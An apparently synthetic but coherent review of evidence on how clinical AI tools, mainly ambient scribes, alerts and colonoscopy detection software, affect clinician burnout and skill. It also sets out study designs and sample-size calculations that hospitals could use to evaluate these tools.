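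The main outcome was time in notes. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians with Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the difference was 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. Relative to the control group, Nabla reduced time in notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while the 1.7% reduction with DAX could easily have been due to chance.

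Physicians with DAX nevertheless reported slightly larger gains in wellbeing than those with Nabla. Compared with the control group, their work exhaustion on the PFI fell by 0.32 points and their task load by 40 points out of 400. With Nabla, exhaustion fell by 0.23 points and task load by 32, and the confidence intervals for both just reached zero. Mini-Z totals rose by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. A rise of about the same size at the cancer centre was not significant, and a hospital needs enough respondents to tell such a change from chance. These were secondary outcomes, which Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm. Physicians also reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally", so some of their effort presumably went into checking.

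The Wisconsin trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone starts without the tool and groups begin using it in random order until all have it. During the rollout, researchers can compare clinicians who have the tool with those still waiting. The 66 clinicians, mostly physicians, formed three groups that started six weeks apart, and the trial ran for 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (0.25 to 0.62) and that time in notes fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day.

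UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, reports a saving of 30 minutes a day in documentation. That figure matches the estimate for after-hours time before Afshar and Baumann removed the outliers, not the estimate for time spent on notes.

The fulfilment results are a real example of the cut-off problem. Average fulfilment rose by just 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This did not count as statistically significant, because the trial had two main outcomes and divided the usual 5% error allowance between them. Yet the share of clinicians above the fulfilment line went from 25.8% to 41.5%, apparently between the start and end of the trial. (The Wisconsin team scored each item from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, so its burnout line is 2.33 and its fulfilment line is 4. A hospital that copied the 1.33 line onto that scale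 would class nearly everyone as burned out.)

Some trials compare scribes with each other. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomly assigned 160 volunteer clinicians to two groups in a crossover trial of two products. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports that burnout and time spent on notes fell in a trial of this kind. A crossover between products is a good way to choose a supplier, but it can't isolate the effect of using a scribe unless clinicians also spend a period without one.

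### Studies without a control group

Hospitals are most likely to hear that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe made by Abridge. This result comes from a study by Olson and colleagues, who surveyed participants in six US health systems before and after the launch. Of the 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys. The burnout result includes only 186 of them, largely because one health system left out the burnout question.

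The survey method probably favoured the tool. Abridge sent out the surveys for five of the six health systems, the answers were not anonymous, and the follow-up questions began "With Abridge". Olson and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have wanted to please the managers who had given them the scribe. The researchers who analysed the data were independent of Abridge.

Olson and colleagues also describe the result as 74% lower odds of burnout, which is easy to misread. The clearest way to report the result is that thirteen fewer clinicians in every hundred had burnout, a fall of a quarter in the share affected. The odds (the number with burnout divided by the number without) fell 41%, from 1.08 to 0.63. The 74% comes from a statistical model of how the odds change for an individual clinician, and such models usually give a larger figure than a comparison of the whole group.

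*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians in voluntary pilots at Mass General Brigham and at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At Mass General Brigham, the share of clinicians with burnout on the Professional Fulfillment Index fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days. Professional fulfilment and intention to leave did not change significantly. At Emory, the number who said documentation had a positive effect on their wellbeing rose from 1 to 20 out of 62.

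These results come from a minority of the people in the pilots. At Mass General Brigham, 265 of 873 clinicians (30%) completed surveys both before launch and at 42 days, and only 22% responded at 84 days, when the questionnaire had 71 questions. Emory received 179 surveys before and 117 after, but the team could match only 62 pairs, or 11% of participants. Giving each respondent a private code to use on both surveys would avoid most of that loss.

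### Why the estimates differ

Controlled and uncontrolled studies differ most clearly on task load. On a common scale of 0 to 100, it fell by 8 to 10 points in the UCLA trial and by about 26 in the uncontrolled six-system study, partly because the six-system survey asked only about notes. Without a control group, the UCLA researchers would have credited Nabla with saving 41 seconds per note instead of 23.

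The gap between uncontrolled studies and randomised trials is less clear for burnout. In Wisconsin, the share above the burnout threshold fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, about as much as at Mass General Brigham. That fall is also close to what the bell-curve rule predicts from the trial's controlled estimate of 0.44 points. The uncontrolled studies may therefore not have exaggerated the fall in burnout by much, or the randomised trials may share some of their biases.

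Volunteer bias alone can't explain the difference between clinicians using the scribe and those still waiting for it in the Wisconsin trial, because both groups had volunteered. But the trial admitted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, so the result may not hold where a hospital makes it compulsory.

Non-response could have greatly inflated the Mass General Brigham figure. Among the 265 clinicians who answered both surveys, 56 fewer were burned out at 42 days. If the other 608 started with the same burnout rate and did not change, burnout across the whole pilot would have fallen by 6 percentage points (56 of 873) instead of 21. That assumption is harsh, but nobody can rule it out from the survey. But in Wisconsin, clinicians completed 99.7% of the surveys and exhaustion still fell, so non-response can't account for the whole benefit.

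If the benefit came from novelty, it would fade, and so far it hasn't. The fall in burnout at Mass General Brigham was about as large at 84 days as at 42, though fewer people answered at 84 days. Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the effect in Wisconsin changed over 24 weeks. But none of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians for more than six months, which is short for a condition that builds up slowly.

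Gong and colleagues also combined three studies of work exhaustion, which fell by an average of 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.58), although one of the studies tested a tool for answering patients' messages instead of a scribe. They calculated that the effect at a new hospital would probably lie between a fall of 1.03 points and a rise of 0.33 (the prediction interval). A hospital therefore can't assume that its own staff will benefit, even though the average is encouraging.

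Even in a randomised trial, clinicians always know whether they have a scribe, and people who have just received something they wanted may report feeling better regardless of what it does.

### A tool that clinicians stopped using

A 2026 trial makes this explanation harder to dismiss. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises a preprint by Chin, Zhu, Vangala and colleagues about an AI chart-summary tool built into Epic's record system. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes 284 outpatient physicians randomly assigned to the tool or to usual care for 90 days. Lukac, who led the UCLA scribe trial, is among the authors.

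The tool generated 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. That share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third, though about two-thirds of clinicians were still using the tool at least occasionally in the third month. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, and 57.1% of users raised concerns about accuracy or other limitations. Yet task load was 27 points lower on a 400-point scale, overall burnout was 0.20 points lower, and work exhaustion was 0.24 points lower.

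The fall in exhaustion is almost the same as the 0.23 points for Nabla in the scribe trial. Perhaps the summaries helped with the few very complicated charts that had been wearing people out. Or perhaps much of the improvement came from being in the group that got the tool. If so, part of the benefit from scribes may have the same cause. The confidence intervals in the scribe trial are wide enough to allow either explanation.

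A hospital could test whether the tool itself reduces burnout by giving the comparison group an alternative, such as better note templates and a training session as long as the one for the tool's users. It should also track use of the tool alongside burnout. If burnout scores improve while use falls sharply, the hospital has reason to doubt that the tool caused the improvement and good reason not to renew the licence.

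Clinicians may lose interest in AI summaries because they have to check them for errors. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot of AI chart summaries for breast surgeons in which clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases. The pilot did not show a definite fall in cognitive load.

### Where the saved minutes go

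Work intensification means fitting more work, or harder work, into the same hours. An AI scribe can cause it if managers use the time saved to schedule more patients. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends 4.5 minutes on each note, or 90 minutes a day. With a scribe, each note takes 4 minutes, and the clinic raises the number of patients to 23. Time per note has fallen by 11%, but the doctor now spends 92 minutes a day on notes and has three more people to examine, advise and follow up.

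The 22 minutes a day saved in Wisconsin would not cover even one extra 20-minute appointment and its note. There is still pressure to add one, because hospitals have to pay for the software and patients are waiting. Olson and colleagues found that clinicians became more willing to add an urgent patient to a session, and counted this as a benefit. The number of extra patients clinicians thought they could see did not change.

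epocrates summarises a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which AI drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. The researchers found signs of lower burnout despite modest time savings, and warned that the benefit could disappear if hospitals turned it into pressure to see more patients. Nobody seems to have tested that directly. A hospital could do so fairly cheaply by recording visits per session, appointment length and inbox time next to time in notes, and by reporting minutes per day as well as per visit. If time in notes falls while visits and inbox time rise, clinicians haven't got the time back.

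### Alerts and other decision support

AI scribes take over a task that many doctors dislike, whereas alerts add work because somebody has to check them. Gong and colleagues describe a study of a sepsis model in a children's emergency department, in which task load among 40 clinicians and nurses rose from 43 to 57 out of 100. In a German radiology department that introduced computer-aided detection for prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but reported workload did not change significantly.

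Decision support doesn't always add to workload. In a simulation with 44 physicians and nurses managing massive blood transfusions, the task load score was 57 with a decision support tool and 65 with paper guidance. Staff in the simulation already had a decision to make, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts people who are doing something else. This difference may affect workload more than whether the software contains AI.

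People with alert fatigue respond less to alerts because they receive too many. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, 880 of them with computer-aided detection (CADe). They compared the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous). The rate was higher with CADe only in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day, at 49.9% compared with 39.4% without it. From the fourth procedure onwards, the rate was 39.9% with CADe and 40.9% without.

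The rate without CADe held steady all day, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. But Huang and colleagues inferred alert fatigue from the pattern without measuring it. They did not report how often endoscopists ignored the boxes or ask how tired they felt, and patients later in the day may have differed. The pattern itself is also uncertain. CADe's advantage shrank by 11.5 percentage points between early and late procedures, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a plausible range of about zero to 24 points for that change.

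A hospital could look for alert fatigue more directly by checking whether staff act on a smaller share of alerts as they receive more during a shift. It would need to account for how many of the alerts were correct, since staff are right to ignore false alarms. A short task-load questionnaire at the start and end of the shift would show whether staff also feel more strained.

Decision support that arrives before an appointment may affect clinicians more like a scribe does. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) studied Limbic Access, a chatbot that questions people referring themselves to NHS talking therapy services. It gives the practitioner a report with likely problems, symptom scores and a risk level. The researchers asked 131 practitioners to compare recent assessments that had such a report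 with those that didn't. Wellbeing averaged 4.7 out of 6 with the report and 3.8 without, while cognitive load averaged 3.5 with it and 3.9 without.

Practitioners plausibly feel less anxious when they know something about the patient in advance, but this study is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Practitioners filled in one survey from memory, and the wellbeing questions were new and untested. The questions covered feelings about assessments, which is much narrower than burnout. Patients chose their own route into the service, so those who used the chatbot may have been easier to assess. Some of the researchers were employees of Limbic, which makes the tool. The abstract also suggests that heavier workloads magnified all the benefits, but workload made a significant difference only to how easy practitioners found the tasks.

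### What is known about nurses

Nurses took part in only three of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed, and none of the three was about scribes. Two were the sepsis alert study and the transfusion simulation. The third was a Korean trial with 120 nurses, in which one of three groups used an app that gave personalised help with burnout. Burnout fell in that group over four weeks, but the app was not a clinical AI tool, so the result does not show how such tools affect nurses. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether the tools nurses use most, such as deterioration alerts and remote monitoring, raise or lower their burnout.

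To fill the gap, hospitals need to adapt the surveys and metrics designed for doctors before using them with nurses. The PFI's questions make sense for nurses, but its cut-off was set using data from physicians, so the mean score is safer to use. The audit-log measure of after-hours work is based on a clinic schedule, whereas a ward nurse who falls behind stays late or misses a break. Better measures would be alerts per shift, minutes spent answering them, overtime and missed breaks. Elven Mitchell's hospital, where nurses must evaluate every alert from a remote team, could use these measures to work out how much extra work the false alerts create.

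An evaluation of a tool for doctors should also include nurses. One primary care doctor at Mass General Brigham complained that the AI scribe's bulky notes took other members of the care team longer to read. If a doctor saves 23 seconds writing a note but three nurses each spend ten seconds longer reading it, the team loses seven seconds overall, while a survey of doctors would still show a benefit.

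## Measuring loss of clinical skill

To measure loss of skill, an evaluator has to see how well clinicians work with the AI switched off. A questionnaire can measure burnout, because exhausted clinicians usually know they are exhausted, but clinicians who are losing a skill may not notice, because the AI makes up for it. The hospital may not notice either, because its results stay good.

### Why skill loss is invisible while the AI is on

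Suppose 100 polyps are visible during a week of colonoscopies. The software marks 90 of them, and the endoscopist would spot 80 without help. If the software and the endoscopist miss polyps independently, together they miss only 2 (10% of 20) and find 98. If the endoscopist gets worse and would spot only 60 unaided, together they still find 96. Unaided performance has fallen by 20 points, but the hospital sees a fall of only 2, which it could easily attribute to chance. Some polyps are hard for both to see, so the real figures would differ, but most of the loss could stay hidden until the software failed or somebody switched it off.

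Good results with AI are also a poor measure of what clinicians are learning. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, cites research showing that effort during practice can help people retain what they learn. An AI tool may remove that effort. A doctor who works through a difficult case could get the same score as one who approves the AI's answer.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

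Deskilling is the easiest skill problem to detect, because evaluators can compare clinicians' performance with their own earlier unaided results. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls it the most visible of the three skill problems for this reason. The comparison requires a baseline from before the AI was introduced.

Trainees who never learned a skill have no earlier result to serve as a baseline, so the evaluator has to compare them with trainees who learned without the tool, as Ekstrom proposes for scribes, or with a fixed pass mark.

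Mis-skilling means learning wrong habits from the AI and keeping them when it is off. Suppose colonoscopy software often fails to mark flat polyps, and a trainee who has learned from its markings stops looking for that kind. The trainee's average score may hardly change, because most polyps aren't flat. An evaluator could detect the problem by giving trainees a test without the AI that includes cases the AI gets wrong, then checking whether those who trained with the AI make the same mistakes more often than those who didn't.

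The closest evidence of mis-skilling comes from *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit over no explanation. But the students could see the explanations as they answered, so the trial does not demonstrate mis-skilling. To show that, students would have to repeat the same errors later, on new cases, without the AI.

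AI can affect the same clinician differently on different tasks. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who does documentation-heavy work better with AI but grows dependent on it for difficult diagnoses. A single test of clinical skill would average the two effects.

### Comparing unaided work before and after launch

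The simplest design compares the same clinicians' unaided work before and after the tool arrives. Using the same people rules out the possibility that one group was better to begin with. However, the design can't separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same period, such as changes in the patients or the workload. It also requires clinicians to keep doing some work without the tool, but many hospitals leave a new tool on all the time.

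Four Polish endoscopy centres had such unaided work because they were in a trial that switched CADe on or off automatically according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced CADe with 648 from the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when staff were getting used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

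The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before the launch of AI to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Random assignment to AI and non-AI days began only after the launch, so it can't correct for differences between the two periods. *Brainrot* (2026) nevertheless describes the drop as if it came from a randomised comparison.

Patients in the second period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45.4% were men, up from 38.0%. Endoscopists find fewer adenomas in younger patients and more in men, so these changes would have opposite effects on the detection rate. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before launch (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). But they adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, and they didn't know why 37% of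 the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists who rush may withdraw the camera too quickly and miss polyps, but the study had no data on withdrawal times.

The results on AI days are a further reason for caution. The detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% on non-AI days but below the 28.4% before launch. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If the rate on non-AI days had fallen only because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, a gain of that size would have brought the rate on AI days to about 27%, close to the actual result. Skill loss that affected both kinds of day would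 produce similar figures.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published objections to the study, including that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for the total number of adenomas. The average per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, but the average varies more by chance, so the same proportional fall is less likely to be statistically significant.

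The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancers, because the number found per colonoscopy stayed at 0.06. But only about 90 were found in total, and the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of nearly half. If endoscopists did get worse, it may have been mainly at finding small polyps.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that groups with unusually high starting rates tend to drop back by chance.

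The endoscopists also hadn't used the software for long. Over the three months, each did an average of about 40 AI-assisted procedures that counted in the analysis. They had 27 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp in that time. A lapse in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when CADe was on. A lapse in attention would be just as bad for patients on non-AI days as a loss of skill, but the hospital could probably correct it faster.

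### Taking the tool away

In a withdrawal design, clinicians work without the tool, then with it, then without it again, so the evaluator can see whether any gain or loss persists after the tool is removed. But clinicians also change with time and practice, and the evaluator needs a comparison group that never had the tool to separate those changes from its effect. If skill recovers quickly after the tool is removed, a long final phase will make the loss look smaller than it was at first.

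*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger.

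Among the experienced endoscopists, that share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the less experienced, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The less experienced group's increase with the AI was statistically significant, but neither group's share differed significantly between the first and last phases.

Most of the less experienced group's rise to a final 36.3% comes from a change in who did the procedures rather than from lasting learning. The three endoscopists with the highest starting rates did 41% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and 71% in the last. If all seven had kept their starting rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences between endoscopists and found an odds ratio of 1.03, or almost no change.

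That result doesn't exclude some skill loss either. The less experienced group's last-phase procedures took place an average of 17 months after its first-phase procedures, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a decline. The patients also changed in ways that made polyps easier to find. For example, the group saw fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, and endoscopists found far fewer polyps in those patients.

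### Running AI rooms alongside non-AI rooms

A hospital can also install the tool in some rooms and not others, so that seasonal changes and staff shortages affect both kinds of room at once. This works well for measuring how much the AI helps while it is on. It is a weaker test of deskilling, because the same clinicians usually work in both kinds of room, so the results in the non-AI rooms also come from people who use AI. Only the trend in those rooms over time can show skill loss, and it has the same weaknesses as any before-and-after comparison. To avoid them, the hospital would need some clinicians who never work in the AI rooms.

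Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. They matched patients from the two kinds of room on recorded characteristics and analysed 4,712 of them, half from each. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total of results. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The line stays level on average if the endoscopist meets the target and drifts downwards if their detection rate falls below it.

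In the non-AI rooms, endoscopists who started with detection rates of at least 25% improved over the three years, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

But the two groups of patients may have differed despite the matching. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the non-AI rooms and 16 in the AI rooms. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues argue that CADe was unlikely to have affected the detection of lesions this large (about 20 mm on average), and that the patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the findings but notes that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the software.

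### Whether the colonoscopy studies conflict

| Study | Outcome | Experience | When unaided work took place | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | At least one adenoma | Over 2,000 colonoscopies | On non-AI days, in the first three months of AI use | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Over 1,000 colonoscopies | After the AI had gone | 28.3% to 27.2% |
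| Pedersen and colleagues | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | After the AI had gone | 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues | Adenomas | No beginners | In non-AI rooms, over three years of AI use | No decline |

The Polish and Norwegian results differ less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish interval is 0.53 to 0.89, so any odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 fits both studies, which corresponds to a fall of roughly two to five percentage points. A rough test of whether the two odds ratios differ gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is only weak evidence that they do.

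Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI, so a temporary lapse could have faded. Timing would not explain why detection did not decline in Japan, where endoscopists also moved between rooms with and without AI.

Polyp size could also be part of the explanation. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, and detection of advanced adenomas held steady in Poland, so both results are consistent with a loss limited to small polyps. The Japanese study again doesn't fit, unless three years of ordinary improvement hid the loss.

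Experience is a less promising explanation. The editorial on the Japanese study states that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish study included none.

The Polish estimate is probably too high, given the changes in patients and workload. A smaller lapse is still plausible when experienced endoscopists alternate between working with and without AI. None of the studies shows a lasting loss of skill. They also had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the AI, so nobody can tell how much detection would have changed without it.

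### How many procedures a comparison needs

A hospital that wants to run its own comparison can estimate the number of procedures it needs in each period as follows:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The constant 7.85 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% requires 7.85 × 0.3732 ÷ 0.0036, or about 813 procedures per period. Detecting a fall half that size, from 28% to 25%, would require about 3,400.

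The formula treats every procedure as independent, but procedures by the same endoscopist tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity on a scale where 0 means none. To allow for it, the evaluator multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

where m is the number of procedures per endoscopist. With 40 procedures each and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.78. The hospital then needs about 1,450 procedures per period, from about 36 endoscopists.

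A small department can't make up for having fewer endoscopists by asking each to do more procedures. At a correlation of 0.02, one endoscopist's results never count as more than 50 independent procedures (1 ÷ 0.02), however many they do. Sixteen endoscopists could provide the equivalent of at most 800, short of the 813 needed. These figures are conservative if the same people work in both periods, because stable differences between them cancel out. A hospital needs the full number only if endoscopists change by very different amounts.

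Even by the simple formula, the Polish study was slightly too small to detect a fall from 28% to 22% reliably, and small studies that find a significant fall tend to exaggerate it. For the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues planned for at least 688 procedures per phase in each experience group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370. The trial could easily have missed a change of that size.

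These numbers are too imprecise for judging individuals. An endoscopist with a true detection rate of 28% could easily score anywhere from 14% to 42% over 40 procedures.

### Periodic AI-off sessions

Most hospitals can't collect 1,450 colonoscopies done without AI, and patients might be worse off if they did. The Polish figures for AI and non-AI days suggest that the AI finds an adenoma in three more patients out of every hundred. If so, about 40 of the 1,450 patients would be left with adenomas that the AI would have helped to find. Measuring skill on simulated cases avoids this harm.

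To test polyp detection, the hospital could prepare two sets of colonoscopy recordings, A and B, with polyps that experts have already located. Before launch, half the endoscopists would review set A and half set B, all without AI. Six months later, they would swap sets. If one set is harder, half the group would review it before launch and the other half afterwards, so the difference cancels out. Staff at a site that doesn't yet have the tool could serve as a comparison group by taking the same tests at the same times.

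When every endoscopist reviews the same recorded colonoscopies, changes in patients can't affect the result. The evaluator also knows how many polyps each person missed, which nobody can know after a real colonoscopy. But a recording tests only whether someone recognises a polyp on screen, not whether they can steer the camera behind a fold to find it, so a hospital with a simulation centre should also use a physical model.

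The larger weakness is that people try harder when they know they are being tested. A simulated session measures clinicians at their best, which may be better than how they perform late on a busy afternoon. If the Polish endoscopists had merely become less attentive, they might have passed such a test easily.

Some AI-off sessions should therefore use real patients. The hospital should choose the days in advance, as the Polish centres did, so that clinicians can't switch the tool back on for cases they find hard. It should compare the results with those of earlier patients of similar age and sex who came for the same reason. Clinicians who do well in simulation but worse with real patients on AI-off days probably have a problem with attention, while those who do worse in both settings have probably lost skill.

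In radiology, a hospital can measure unaided performance every day without switching the AI off if radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's marks and the software saves their first answer. This also gives radiologists regular practice at reading unaided. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* distinguishes this approach from showing the marks from the start. Reading the scan first and then seeing the marks took about 78 seconds longer per case than reading without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

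That first answer isn't a perfect substitute for an AI-off session, because the radiologist knows AI help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

Greengrass recommends regular reasoning exercises without AI, as do Xu and colleagues, but no trial has yet tested either proposal. Greengrass adds that clinicians should be able to reason without worrying that managers will use the record against them. Otherwise they may hide their doubts or avoid the sessions. A hospital could report only group results and give each clinician their own score privately.

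### Trainees, radiology and language models

The clearest evidence against never-skilling comes from medical students learning to read lung scans. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the second, which had 240 students, one group read 15 cases with AI and then 15 without it. They got 88% of the later cases right, compared with 78% for students who had never had AI.

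The software showed the students a suspicious nodule, its features and the probability of cancer, but they still had to make the diagnosis themselves. Because it was right in 83% of the cases, it also gave them something like an answer key while they practised. The experiment therefore suggests that AI can teach beginners, at least over a single set of cases. It can't show whether a radiologist who spends five years with the software could work without it.

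In the first experiment, which had 336 students, those who had AI only during a 25-minute training workshop were later more accurate without it than those who had never had it (71% compared with 68%), because they raised fewer false alarms. But they also caught about 5 percentage points fewer of the cancers, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. Accuracy alone would have hidden this possible problem, so a hospital that tests unaided skill should report missed disease and false alarms separately.

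Smaller studies also suggest that AI can help people learn. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound scans. Those who studied with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, compared with 54 for residents taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robotic suturing on a kidney model while AI displayed the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed a control group in three tests without the guidance.

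Results for language models outside medicine are less encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews a randomised experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later unaided test than students who had practised without AI. A version of the AI designed as a tutor largely prevented this harm. *Brainrot* describes Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood code less well and were worse at finding errors, especially if they used the AI passively.

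The difference may depend on how much of the task the learner still has to do. The medical students had to weigh the software's evidence and decide, whereas a chatbot can produce a finished answer. Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, makes a similar distinction in Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (2026). She sees deskilling where AI replaces mental effort and some signs of improvement where AI requires it, but warns that existing studies differ too much to compare.

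If that is right, language models that propose a diagnosis threaten skill more than software that marks a scan. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring doctors' unaided reasoning before and after long use of these models. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish colonoscopy study. Xu and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mostly conceptual arguments, one-off observations and simulations.

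A hospital could start by giving doctors written cases to work through without AI, then scoring how many reasonable diagnoses they consider as well as whether they reach the right one. Xu and colleagues predict that doctors who habitually start from an AI's account of a case will come up with a narrower range of possibilities on their own. A doctor whose range has narrowed could still get the easy cases right.

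Some educators would delay access to AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' use of AI in patient care until they have basic competence. Nan Liu of the Duke-NUS Medical School told Cottingham that students should first show they can reason independently, then practise finding the AI's errors. The experiments with lung scans are a reason not to ban trainees from using AI completely. A sensible compromise would be to let beginners learn with AI but require them to pass a test without it before they rely on it with patients.

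### Which skills to keep

Some skill loss may be harmless if patients do better with the AI than they did before it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre on the Polish study used the words "who cares if more cancer is identified" to sum up this side of the debate.

Whether it matters depends largely on how often the tool fails or is absent. Suppose the AI raises detection from 28% to 32% when it is on, but unaided detection falls to 22%. Patients gain 4 points when the AI is on and lose 6 when it is off. The break-even point is

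gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 40%

so the AI could be off for up to 40% of procedures before overall detection fell below its original level. If it is off for only 2% of them, overall detection is 31.8%, and the average patient is clearly better off despite the skill loss.

The calculation works only if the AI improves detection. The same expert said that the AI in Poland still spotted more cancers overall, but the study measured adenomas, and detection on days when the AI was used was lower than before its introduction. Taken at face value, those figures show no gain to offset the loss of skill, however reliable the AI is.

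An average also hides differences between failures. When the software is visibly off, staff can slow down, call a colleague or postpone a routine procedure. They can't do that if the AI is on but has started missing things, perhaps after an update or because a new group of patients differs from those in its training data. The expert countered that a biased AI without supervision could make its own mistakes on a massive scale.

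Hospitals should consider how often an AI tool fails, whether staff would notice, and how long they would have to respond. They can tolerate some loss of skill in writing notes, since doctors who have grown slow at it can still write them during an outage, but not the same loss in recognising sepsis, because the patient may deteriorate before anyone finds help. Endoscopists also have to keep their skill at examining the bowel wall, since computer-aided detection can mark only what the camera shows.

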